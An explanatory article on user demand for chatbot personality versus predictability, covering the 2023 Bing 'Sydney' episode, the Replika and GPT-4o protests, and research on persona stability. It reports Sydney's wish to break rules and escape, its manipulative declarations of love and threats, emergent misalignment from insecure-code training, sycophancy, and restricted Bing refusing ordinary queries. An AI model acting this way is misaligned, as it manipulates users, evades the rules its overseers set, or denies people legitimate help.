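# Do users want AI chatbots with personality or predictable assistants? Demand, product adoption and the commercial incentive to align models

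## What personality and predictability mean in a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Companies sell two main kinds of chatbot. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, help with many tasks, from drafting letters to writing code. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer friendship, romance or role-play.

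People want different things from chatbots. Some users protested when Microsoft restricted Bing's chatbot in 2023, and others when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025 and 2026. Other customers, especially businesses, pay for an assistant that behaves the same way every time. Preferences also differed among participants in *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of the styles chatbots use to give feedback. Some enjoyed replies they described as "sassy", and others found them rude or condescending. Customer demand also matters for alignment, the work of making a model act as intended, because a company has a commercial reason to do that work only if somebody will pay for the result.

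### Four properties in one question

The question of whether users want personality or predictability combines four properties of a chatbot, and a company can change any one of them without much effect on the others. A chatbot therefore doesn't have to lose predictability to gain personality, although the question assumes that it does.

Personality is the stable manner a chatbot shows in conversation, such as warmth, humour, opinions and emotional expression. If a user mentions failing an exam, one chatbot might respond with sympathy and a joke, and another with a revision timetable. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, "relatively stable tendencies and patterns of behaviour" that give an impression of individuality, and assumes nothing about consciousness. It adds that users perceive a personality even where nobody designed one,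 so a plain assistant has a manner too. Researchers do not agree on how to measure personality, so two experiments that both "vary personality" may be varying different things. Many researchers borrow the "Big Five" traits of human psychology, but when Dregger and colleagues tested their own model, agreeableness and conscientiousness only partly carried over to machines, and extraversion did not appear as a separate trait.

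The second property is variation between answers to the same message. A user who asks twice for a dinner recipe may get lentil soup the first time and fried rice the second. This does no harm, but similar variation in answers about payroll tax would. Variation contributes to unpredictability, the degree to which a user cannot foresee how the chatbot will respond to a given message, but the two are distinct. A chatbot that always gives the same odd answer will surprise a new user, and a regular user may foresee the meaning of a reply even if its wording changes daily.

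A chatbot has version stability if it behaves the same way after an update or a model replacement. Suppose a school uses a tutoring chatbot that gives hints, and after an update it gives full solutions. The school may not learn of the change in advance, because cloud providers may replace a model without notice and keep its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Customers can test for such changes, but one odd reply is weak evidence because a chatbot's answers vary anyway. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to words on different occasions. Ordinary users have no such tools. Lange (2026) stresses in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developer can revise a chatbot's persona and memory at will, while the user can do little except adjust some settings or leave.

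Constraint, finally, is a limit the company sets on what the chatbot may say or how long it may talk. Examples include a refusal to suggest a drug dose and Microsoft's 2023 cap on the length of conversations with Bing's chatbot. A constraint can make a chatbot more predictable if the refusal is fixed and easy to foresee, or less predictable if the boundary is vague and users have to guess which message will trigger it.

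There is direct evidence that a language model can play a distinctive character consistently from one conversation to the next. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to play people with strong, moderate or slight signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model wrote an account of a working day and filled in a clinical questionnaire, 50 times for each combination of persona and instruction wording, and three models that had not seen the instructions rated the accounts. The assigned persona explained about 90% of the differences in scores, while variation between repeated runs under identical conditions explained only about 7%. The strong persona was also more consistent than the moderate one, probably because a sharply defined character leaves a model less room for interpretation. Over conversations of 18 turns, the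 models kept describing themselves in the same way, but the strong and moderate personas faded in the raters' scores. The study tested only ADHD profiles, so it does not show that traits such as warmth or wit would be equally consistent.

Chatbots can give inconsistent answers even on dry tasks. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers had DeepSeek answer the same 44 questions about the same scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between runs was 0.66, on a measure where 1 means a match. Factual items, such as the publication reference, scored 0.92, but open-ended questions lowered the average. Consistency also varies by model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested how consistently models predict a survey respondent's answers to two questions from a profile, with ten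 repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost perfectly consistent, at about 0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4-mini reached only 0.60 on one of the questions.

A model's personality may also be consistent in one setting but change in another. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), language models showed a reproducible personality under neutral conditions, but it shifted when researchers placed the models in different imagined locations and events. The shifts were larger and less regular in agent systems, which use models to carry out multi-step tasks.

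### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text in books, code, web forums and other sources. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model can do this well only by learning to simulate the people and characters in the text, because what comes next in a story depends on what its characters want. On this account, a pretrained model can simulate many different characters.

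The developer then trains the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Much of this is preference training, in which people (or a model imitating their judgments) rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Marks and colleagues see this stage as refining one of the characters the model can play, the Assistant. Their evidence includes experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, presumably because complying then implied nothing bad about the character. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a company that trains one trait, such as friendliness, may unintentionally change others. One possible side effect is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear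 even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

Companies also shape chatbots through written instructions. They publish long documents describing the behaviour they are training towards, and they or their business customers can add instructions before a conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains one such document, which separates hard rules that nobody outside the company can override from defaults that users and business customers can. For example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but should refuse a request for help with a bomb. Tone is a default, so users and business customers can adjust a chatbot's personality within the hard rules. OpenAI gives predictability as one reason for having defaults, and concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

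Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that clear rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot. Anthropic still generally prefers to cultivate judgment, and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be severe. One reason is that training a model to follow a narrow rule can affect its wider personality. A model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does not serve the person, might come to act as if it cares more about covering itself than about the user.

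A chatbot also has parts outside the model. One is a filter, a separate check that can block a message or a reply. OpenAI lists monitoring, policy enforcement and memory among the parts of its product outside the model. When a familiar chatbot turns curt, users usually cannot tell whether the company retrained the model, rewrote its instructions or tightened a filter.

The last step is random sampling. The model does not output a sentence directly. It gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. For a token *i* with score $z_i$, the probability is

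$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. Take two candidates with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first wins 73% of the time, at 0.5 it wins 88%, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches zero the software always picks the top-scoring token, and the answers ought to be identical.

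Even at temperature zero, a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses varied because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes with demand, which changes the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers. This creates tiny differences that can tip a close choice between two words. With modified software the company got 1,000 identical answers, but in a separate speed test on a smaller model the job took 42 seconds instead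 of 26. A provider can therefore make answers exactly repeatable without changing the chatbot's manner, if it accepts slower service.

### Alignment with whose wishes

Calling a model "aligned" is incomplete without saying whose intention it fulfils: the developer's, the user's in the moment, the user's on reflection, or society's. For example, a man might ask a chatbot to agree that his friends have betrayed him. In the moment he wants agreement, but on reflection he might prefer a candid opinion. The developer wants a reply that follows its rules and, very likely, a customer who renews. Society has an interest in the friends, who are not there to give their side.

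In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, published before chatbots became mass products, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions and behaviour from what the person would want if rational and informed. He treats objective interests as a separate target, because even a well-informed person can want something self-destructive. His last target is values, because what serves one person may wrong another. Anthropic's document also uses the idea of reflection, accepting users' reliance on Claude only where they would "endorse" it "on reflection".

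These wishes can conflict. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among the AI system, the user, the developer and society, and lists as one failure a system that favours the developer at the user's expense, for instance through manipulation. Lange identifies a commercial source of that failure. He argues that a company has a conflict of loyalty towards its users when figures for engagement, retention or satisfaction shape how it trains its model, even if no user is harmed. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for user benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. Only the product's behaviour can show whether the company keeps that commitment.

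### Adoption and preference

Claims about what "the market wants" usually rest on adoption, which covers four separate measures: trying a product, returning to it, using it heavily (many messages or long hours), and paying for it through a subscription or fee. Companies track return use as retention, the share of users who are still using a product after a set time. A product can do well on one measure and poorly on another. A bizarre chatbot may attract many curious visitors who never come back, and a firm may pay for accounts its staff rarely open.

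Heavy use is especially hard to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat records of people caught up in delusional exchanges with chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation in an unusual group, and it does not show that romance caused the longer conversations. Still, the study shows that long conversations can accompany serious trouble, and a company that measured success only by the number of messages would have counted these users as successes.

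Economists separate stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what they choose, use or pay for. Dregger and colleagues measured stated preference in three experiments with 395 participants in total, and found that a chatbot's personality affected satisfaction and the intention to keep using it. These results don't show whether the participants would have come back a month later. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another limit of asking people, which is that users seldom say how they want an assistant to treat them and instead show it through reactions, such as correcting it or letting a shortcut pass. The same person may also want an assistant to behave differently at work and at home.

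Gabriel gives several reasons to doubt that behaviour is enough to establish what people want. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they give too little weight to the future. They also adapt to what they have and stop hoping for more. Any observed choice is consistent with many different wishes, and choices reveal preferences only among options that people have encountered. The last point matters a good deal for chatbots, because if no company sells a warm assistant with a guarantee that it will stay the same for five years, sales figures can't measure how many people would buy one.

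Each kind of evidence on demand therefore captures only part of it, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Kind of evidence | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports | What happened with one product or user | Unusual cases attract the most attention |
| Protests | How strongly some users object to a change | Contented and indifferent users stay silent |
| Experiments | The effect of one deliberate difference | Contact is often brief, and intentions stand in for later use |
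| Ratings | Which answer people prefer on reading it | A pleasing answer may be wrong or bad for the reader |
| Usage data | Returning and heavy use | Benefit, habit and compulsion look alike |
| Business purchases | What organisations pay for | The buyer is often not the user, and price and capability also count |
| Companies' product changes | What a company expects to pay off or avert trouble | Motives are mixed and seldom public |

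## The 2023 restrictions on Bing's chatbot and the reaction to them

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft unveiled a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that used technology from OpenAI, and began admitting testers from a waiting list. Some testers soon published hostile or amorous conversations with the chatbot, and on 17 February Microsoft limited how long people could talk to it and what they could talk about. Many users complained, and within four days Microsoft began to loosen the limits. The episode is an early record of users losing a chatbot's personality, but they lost several other things at the same time, so it is hard to treat their complaints as evidence of demand for personality.

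### The preview and the "Sydney" conversations

Testers found that the chatbot could behave in two very different ways. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose (2023) called the first "Search Bing" and compared it to a cheerful but erratic librarian, useful for summarising news or finding a cheap lawn mower. The second emerged in long conversations about personal subjects and used the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Microsoft began testing an earlier chat feature with that name in India in late 2020. A user there posted rude replies from it on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, though Mollman's magazine, *Fortune*, could not confirm that they were authentic.

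Some of the hostile conversations began with ordinary questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced an exchange in which a user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because it was due in December 2022, although it also gave the current date as 12 February 2023. O’Brien reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that when an Associated Press reporter asked about the chatbot's past mistakes, it compared the reporter to Hitler, insulted the reporter's looks and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

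Roose's conversation, on the evening of 14 February, lasted two hours. He asked the chatbot how it felt about its rules and what new ability it would like. He then introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot said it wanted to break its rules, escape the chatbox and be alive. About an hour in, it told Roose that it loved him. It later told him that he was unhappily married, and it kept returning to its love for him when he tried to change the subject. Near the end, he asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him advice and links, then declared its love again.

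Roose admits that he pushed the chatbot on purpose, and a later analysis of the transcript suggests that his questions did much to shape its personality. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) notes that the chatbot at first used formal language and described itself as software. Its tone shifted after Roose asked several questions that assumed it had emotions, and it then mirrored and magnified the patterns in his messages. Microsoft had offered a similar explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, its 15 February post on the first week of testing. The post said that the model sometimes reflects the tone of a question, which can lead to "a style we didn't intend".

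Sydney only partly fits the definition of personality as a stable manner. It had a recognisable style, with emotional language and an emoji after nearly every sentence, but users could not easily predict whether it would appear or in what mood. Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce other people's conversations by copying their prompts, but this never seemed to work. People who enjoyed Sydney rarely said whether they liked its manner or the surprise.

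Some of the behaviour was also dangerous. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told O'Brien that it was "disingenuous" of Microsoft to describe the failures as a matter of tone. He said the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. Microsoft had reason to restrict such behaviour whether or not users liked the chatbot's personality.

### The restrictions and their partial reversal

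Microsoft's main remedy was to shorten conversations. Its first-week post blamed sessions of 15 or more questions, saying they could confuse the model or give users time to provoke it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that Microsoft might experiment with limiting the length of sessions. A limit of 15 questions would probably not have been enough, because O'Brien found that the chatbot gave defensive replies after a handful.

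Microsoft chose a much tighter cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply, according to its 17 February post *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic, so the chatbot could no longer draw on the earlier messages. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had curbed the chatbot's emotional language mostly by limiting the length of conversations.

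Microsoft also stopped the chatbot from discussing itself, a third change that users noticed on the same day as the caps, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* describes an example from a few days later. After a reporter thanked the chatbot for being cheerful, Bing offered a ready-made follow-up question, "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When the reporter clicked on it, the chatbot replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Such a refusal is much harder for users to foresee than a five-turn cap they know about, because Bing itself had suggested the question.

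On 21 February Microsoft raised the caps to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Its post *The new Bing and Edge* attributed the original caps to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model. Microsoft said many users had since asked for longer chats so they could search more effectively and interact better with the chat feature. It also promised to stop counting ordinary searches against the daily limit.

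Microsoft soon raised the limits further. Digital Trends reported a rise to 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March. Five days later Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, announced limits of 15 and 150 in a tweet that appears in TechRadar's *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing gets a personality makeover you may not like*. The limits had reached 30 and 300 by 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

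| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft also gave users some control over the chatbot's manner, an early form of the personality settings that other companies offered later. It had mentioned a possible switch between precision and creativity two days before the caps, so the idea predated the protests. TechRadar reported that by 1 March, 90% of users could choose between three tones. Precise gave shorter answers focused on search, Creative gave longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced fell in between. Microsoft said in its update notes that it had also changed behaviours that "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem "defensive or adversarial".

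None of the three tones brought back the Sydney persona. A Gizmodo reporter tested them for *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’* by asking the chatbot for its opinion on bears. In Precise mode, it said it had no personal opinions. In Balanced and Creative modes, it called bears fascinating, with more facts in Creative, including some about the Chicago Bears football team. When the reporter asked whether it was having an existential crisis, the chatbot ended the conversation.

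Usage figures for the tones are weak evidence of what users preferred. In November 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, estimated that 60–70% of people used Balanced and about 15% each used Creative and Precise, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023). Balanced was the default and the fastest, so its popularity is weak evidence that people liked its tone. Among the minority who used another setting, the plain Precise was about as popular as the chatty Creative. TechRadar had noted in March that Creative was getting the most positive feedback, and suspected that this was partly novelty. Parakhin's rough figures are compatible with that. The tones also differed in length as well as manner, so users who chose Creative may simply have wanted more detail.

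### What the complaints were about

Users and journalists called the restricted chatbot "lobotomized", and some were mourning a character. Tangermann, in *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI*, quotes a Reddit user who wrote that "of course MS lobotomized her" after the bad press. Popular Science reported that many users thought the chatbot's eccentricities had made it interesting and versatile. It quoted Peter Yang, a product manager at the games company Roblox, who found it funny that a tool meant to provide answers had attracted people who wanted to feel a connection.

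Other complaints had little to do with the chatbot's personality. Tangermann quotes a software developer who said the caps made it difficult to explore complex coding problems. The developer might have been content with a chatbot that had no personality if it could hold a long conversation. Another user complained that answers had become very short, even after a direct request for detail. Windows Latest (2023) found that the chatbot would no longer create questionnaires, which it had previously done well. Engadget's *Microsoft is already reversing some of the limits*, by contrast, presented the choice of tones as an answer to concerns that the chatbot was too wordy.

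Tangermann also found that the chatbot refused almost any query beyond simple fact-checking, saying it preferred not to continue. Jacob Aron, an editor at *New Scientist*, called the restricted version "useless" and was particularly annoyed that he could not correct the chatbot when it said something false.

These reports show that users had each complaint, but not how common each one was. Journalists chose the quotations, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, where satisfied users had little reason to post. The timing doesn't help much either, because Microsoft introduced the caps and the ban on the chatbot discussing itself together, and users noticed the other changes within days. In its summary of the feedback, Microsoft mentioned searching and interacting in the same sentence and gave no numbers for either.

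Later events partly distinguish complaints about refusals from complaints about conversation length. Microsoft had raised the session cap to 30 by June, yet Windows Latest's *Bing Chat downgrade* (2023) reported in August that users found the chatbot less helpful and often evasive. When the site's writer typed "Bard is better than you", a reference to Google's chatbot, the conversation ended with the familiar apology. Refusals evidently still bothered people after Microsoft had restored much of the length. There is no comparable evidence about the loss of Sydney's personality, because Microsoft did not bring it back while keeping the other limits, so it is unknown how many complaints that would have resolved.

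Microsoft defended the caps with figures from its own records. It said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If so, the caps left most ordinary searches untouched. But they also stopped conversations much shorter than 50 messages, which is 25 turns if Microsoft counted both questions and replies, or 50 if it counted only questions. Microsoft did not publish the share of conversations that ran to, say, 10 or 20 turns.

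Long conversations can also account for a larger share of use than their share of conversations suggests. If 99 conversations have 6 messages each and one has 50, the long one is 1% of the conversations but contains about 8% of the messages. Microsoft's other statistic, on finding answers, has a different limitation, because people who talked to the chatbot for fun were not looking for answers.

In its first-week post, Microsoft wrote that some testers were using the chat for "social entertainment". It called this a case of new technology finding "product-market-fit" (a match between a product and what customers want) for something the company had not fully envisioned. It did not say how many testers used the chat this way. Two days later, it limited how long chat sessions could run, and much of this entertainment had taken place in long sessions.

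The first-week post also contained the most favourable figure of the period, that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. Testers were rating the answers, not the chatbot's personality. Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* repeated the figure and described it as a rating of search and answers. The figure dates from before the caps, so it can't show whether users approved of them.

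### Whether the personality was the product

Shortly before Microsoft imposed the caps, Thompson argued in Stratechery that people wanted the personality more than the search engine. He had started by writing about Bing's factual errors but came to think they were irrelevant. He spent about two hours coaxing the chatbot into different characters, which he found "positively gripping", and was disappointed whenever it ran a web search.

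Thompson concluded from this that a computer that seems human may need only tolerable accuracy to become popular, because people enjoy talking to other people, who are often wrong. He thought the success of ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million users within weeks, already suggested that the breakthrough AI product was "not substance but style". Sydney had told him that he was not a good person and that it would report him to its developers, which he enjoyed but considered very unsuitable for a search engine. He expected large companies to avoid a chatbot like Sydney and some other company to sell one, and said he wanted it himself. John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), agreed that Thompson's exchanges were as captivating as good science fiction.

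Thompson's essay is good evidence that some people wanted Sydney, but weak evidence of how many did or for how long. He is a professional analyst who had been covering Bing all week. He had to keep finding ways around the chatbot's rules, and he compared this to a video game in which the player starts again after each failure. Part of the appeal was solving this puzzle, and that part might have faded once he had solved it.

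His argument from ChatGPT also has a gap, because ChatGPT had won its users with a much milder manner. O'Brien noted that it was far less likely to produce insults and usually declined provocative questions. Its success suggests that many people like conversing with a computer, but not necessarily a volatile one. ChatGPT also kept growing after Microsoft restrained Bing. According to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Grew Another 55.8% in March, Overtaking Bing and DuckDuckGo*, it had nearly 1.6 billion visits in March 2023, against 957 million for Bing. The two products differed in too many ways for these figures to measure the value of a mild manner, but they show that a chatbot could spread very fast without a personality like Sydney's.

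Sydney also lost Microsoft at least one admirer. Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He withdrew the endorsement a week later, after a conversation of about two hours with the chatbot left him fascinated but too unsettled to sleep well. Thompson had spent about as long talking to it, but he wanted more.

A year later Roose's view was more mixed. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he wrote that the most common complaint he heard about chatbots was that they were too boring. People told him that chatbots gave bland responses, refused too many requests and would almost never discuss sensitive subjects. He had tested dozens and found none with Sydney's spark. He attributed this mainly to corporate customers, who in his view are even more averse to risk than the public, and also to companies' fear of regulators, lawsuits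 and bad press. People still disagree about what the Sydney episode shows about companies' incentives.

Roose nonetheless believed that Microsoft "did the right thing" for its business and for the public, and he did not want Sydney back. He objected to the idea that companies had to choose between a chatbot that tries to break up marriages and one that is dull and censorious. He wanted them to allow more creativity while keeping the guardrails against serious harm.

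People who complain to a technology columnist are an unusual group, and Roose gives no sales figures to support his account of companies' motives. He does, however, report roughly the division in the market that Thompson had predicted. By early 2024 no major AI company had replaced Sydney with anything similarly eccentric, while smaller companies such as Replika and Character.AI had built successful businesses on chatbots with strong personalities.

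### Bing's use after the restrictions

Bing's traffic grew in the weeks after the launch, and Microsoft introduced the caps early in that period. Page visits rose by 15.8% between 7 February and 20 March, while Google's fell by almost 1%, according to Similarweb data in Reuters' *OpenAI tech gives Microsoft's Bing a boost in search battle with Google* (2023). Downloads of the Bing app increased eightfold. On 8 March Microsoft said Bing had passed 100 million daily active users and about a third of preview users were new to Bing.

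The 100 million figure covers the whole search engine, and most of those people had no access to the chatbot. Microsoft credited the preview's million or more users with only "a little bit of a boost". About a third of the preview's daily users chatted every day, and 15% of chat sessions involved generating new content. Sessions averaged about three chats, by which Microsoft apparently meant turns. For most of that month, caps limited sessions to five to eight turns, so the average isn't evidence that people preferred short conversations.

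Bing was better at attracting people than at keeping them. EMARKETER's *More users are trying Bing thanks to its GPT-4 integration* concluded in spring 2023 that people had not switched permanently. Bing's US visits jumped after the launch but then grew unevenly, peaking at 13.8 million a day, while Google's never fell below 460 million. The mobile app did better. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT fails to gain market share for Microsoft’s Bing* cites estimates that the app's monthly US users more than doubled in a year, to 3.1 million in the second quarter of 2023, and reached 4.4 million by December. When Quartz asked Mehdi in early 2024 whether AI had raised Bing's market share as much as he wanted, he said Bing had 100 million daily users, the same round figure as in March 2023.

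Bing's share of the search market also changed slowly. According to Search Engine Land's *One year later*, which used data from the analytics firm StatCounter, the share rose from 2.81% in February 2023 to 3.43% in January 2024 worldwide, and from 6.35% to 7.87% in the United States. Even small gains matter to Microsoft, which has said that one percentage point of the search market is worth $2 billion in revenue.

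MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026) gives a longer record, averaging StatCounter's monthly figures by year. Bing's average share of the world market fell from 3.20% in 2022 to 2.98% in 2023, the year the chatbot arrived. It then rose to 3.75% in 2024, 4.03% in 2025 and 4.85% in the first nine months of 2026, with most of the growth coming long after Sydney was gone.

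The early figures don't show whether restraining the chatbot helped or harmed Bing. Microsoft applied the caps to everyone in the preview at once, which left no unrestricted group for comparison. During the same weeks it released mobile apps, added the chatbot to Skype and admitted more testers. In its March post it gave two reasons for Bing's growth, the spread of its Edge browser and better ranking of search results. Publicity about Sydney may also have attracted visitors. Growth from these other sources could have hidden the loss of many users because of the caps, so the figures rule out only a loss large enough to stop Bing as a whole from growing.

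The market share data are even less suited to the question. Microsoft ended the waiting list in May 2023, and most people who tried the chatbot after that had never used the unrestricted version, so they could not miss it. StatCounter measures the visits that search engines send to other websites and does not count AI assistants, so someone who talked to Bing's chatbot for an hour without clicking on a link would not have added to Bing's share.

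Microsoft could have measured the effect of the caps by exempting a random group of testers and comparing how many in each group came back. It did use a control group when it introduced the choice of tones, withholding the feature from 10% of users, but Parakhin's announcement gave no results, and the control group received the feature within about a day.

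## Protests after updates to Replika and ChatGPT

Researchers have studied two other protests much more closely than the one over Bing. The first began in February 2023, when the companion app Replika stopped taking part in sexual role-play, and the second in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Many users of both products wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Their posts are good evidence that some people become strongly attached to a particular chatbot, but weaker evidence of how many customers want that attachment.

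### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Luka, the company behind Replika, markets it as a companion that cares about the user. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, could exchange sexual messages with it, which was called erotic role-play.

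On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italians' data. It cited reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country, without warning users. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why or for how long, and the moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

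On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companion, with erotic role-play restored. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the Italian regulator went on to fine the company €5 million in 2025.

Luka had restricted erotic role-play, but many users felt that their companions' personalities had changed. Users of the free version, which had never included erotic role-play, also wrote that their companions had changed, so the update apparently affected them too.

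De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed Replika users about how attached they were to it. In one survey, 101 people from Reddit forums rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, though less so than with a close family member. In another, 120 users imagined permanently losing Replika, a pet or a favourite brand, among other things, and rated how much they would mourn each loss on a 100-point scale. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, so they distinguished grief from the ordinary annoyance of losing a good product. Both surveys recruited people from Replika's own online communities, who are probably more devoted than the average customer.

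### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had by then been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI also removed the menu for choosing a model, and software instead chose which version of GPT-5 would answer each message. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

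Complaints filled the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost a working routine or suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to cheaper models, and others who missed GPT-4o's personality. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

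Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that technical faults at launch had also made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. Users who called the new model "sterile" in those first days were therefore judging a product that had a different manner and was also not working properly.

OpenAI reversed its decision within days, and by Sunday 10 August Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. He wrote that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". He also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on for work. But he did not promise to keep GPT-4o indefinitely, and said OpenAI would watch how much people used it.

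On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and preferred its warmth and conversational style. It also said that it had since improved the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

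Users had about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. Business and education customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI later gave individual users more notice. Its *Model Release Notes* of May 2026 set a retirement period of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

OpenAI did not say what the 0.1% was a percentage of, so it is hard to convert into a number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated about 100,000 people by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. According to Platformer, ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000.

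The percentage may also understate interest among those who had a choice. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, who had to select it because it was no longer the default. If, for illustration, one user in twenty paid and the 0.1% refers to all users, it would amount to 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Someone who talked to it twice a week would also be missing from the count on most days. Even with these adjustments, only a minority of ChatGPT's customers were choosing GPT-4o by January 2026.

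### What the protesters wrote

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT in the broadest of the studies, a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that Boles summarises. They compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after, and classified each post by its tone and main emotion. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

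Some posts suggested serious distress. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas stresses that the study measured language and made no clinical assessments. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 review of research on altered or lost AI companions, notes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on such companions as a clinical disorder.

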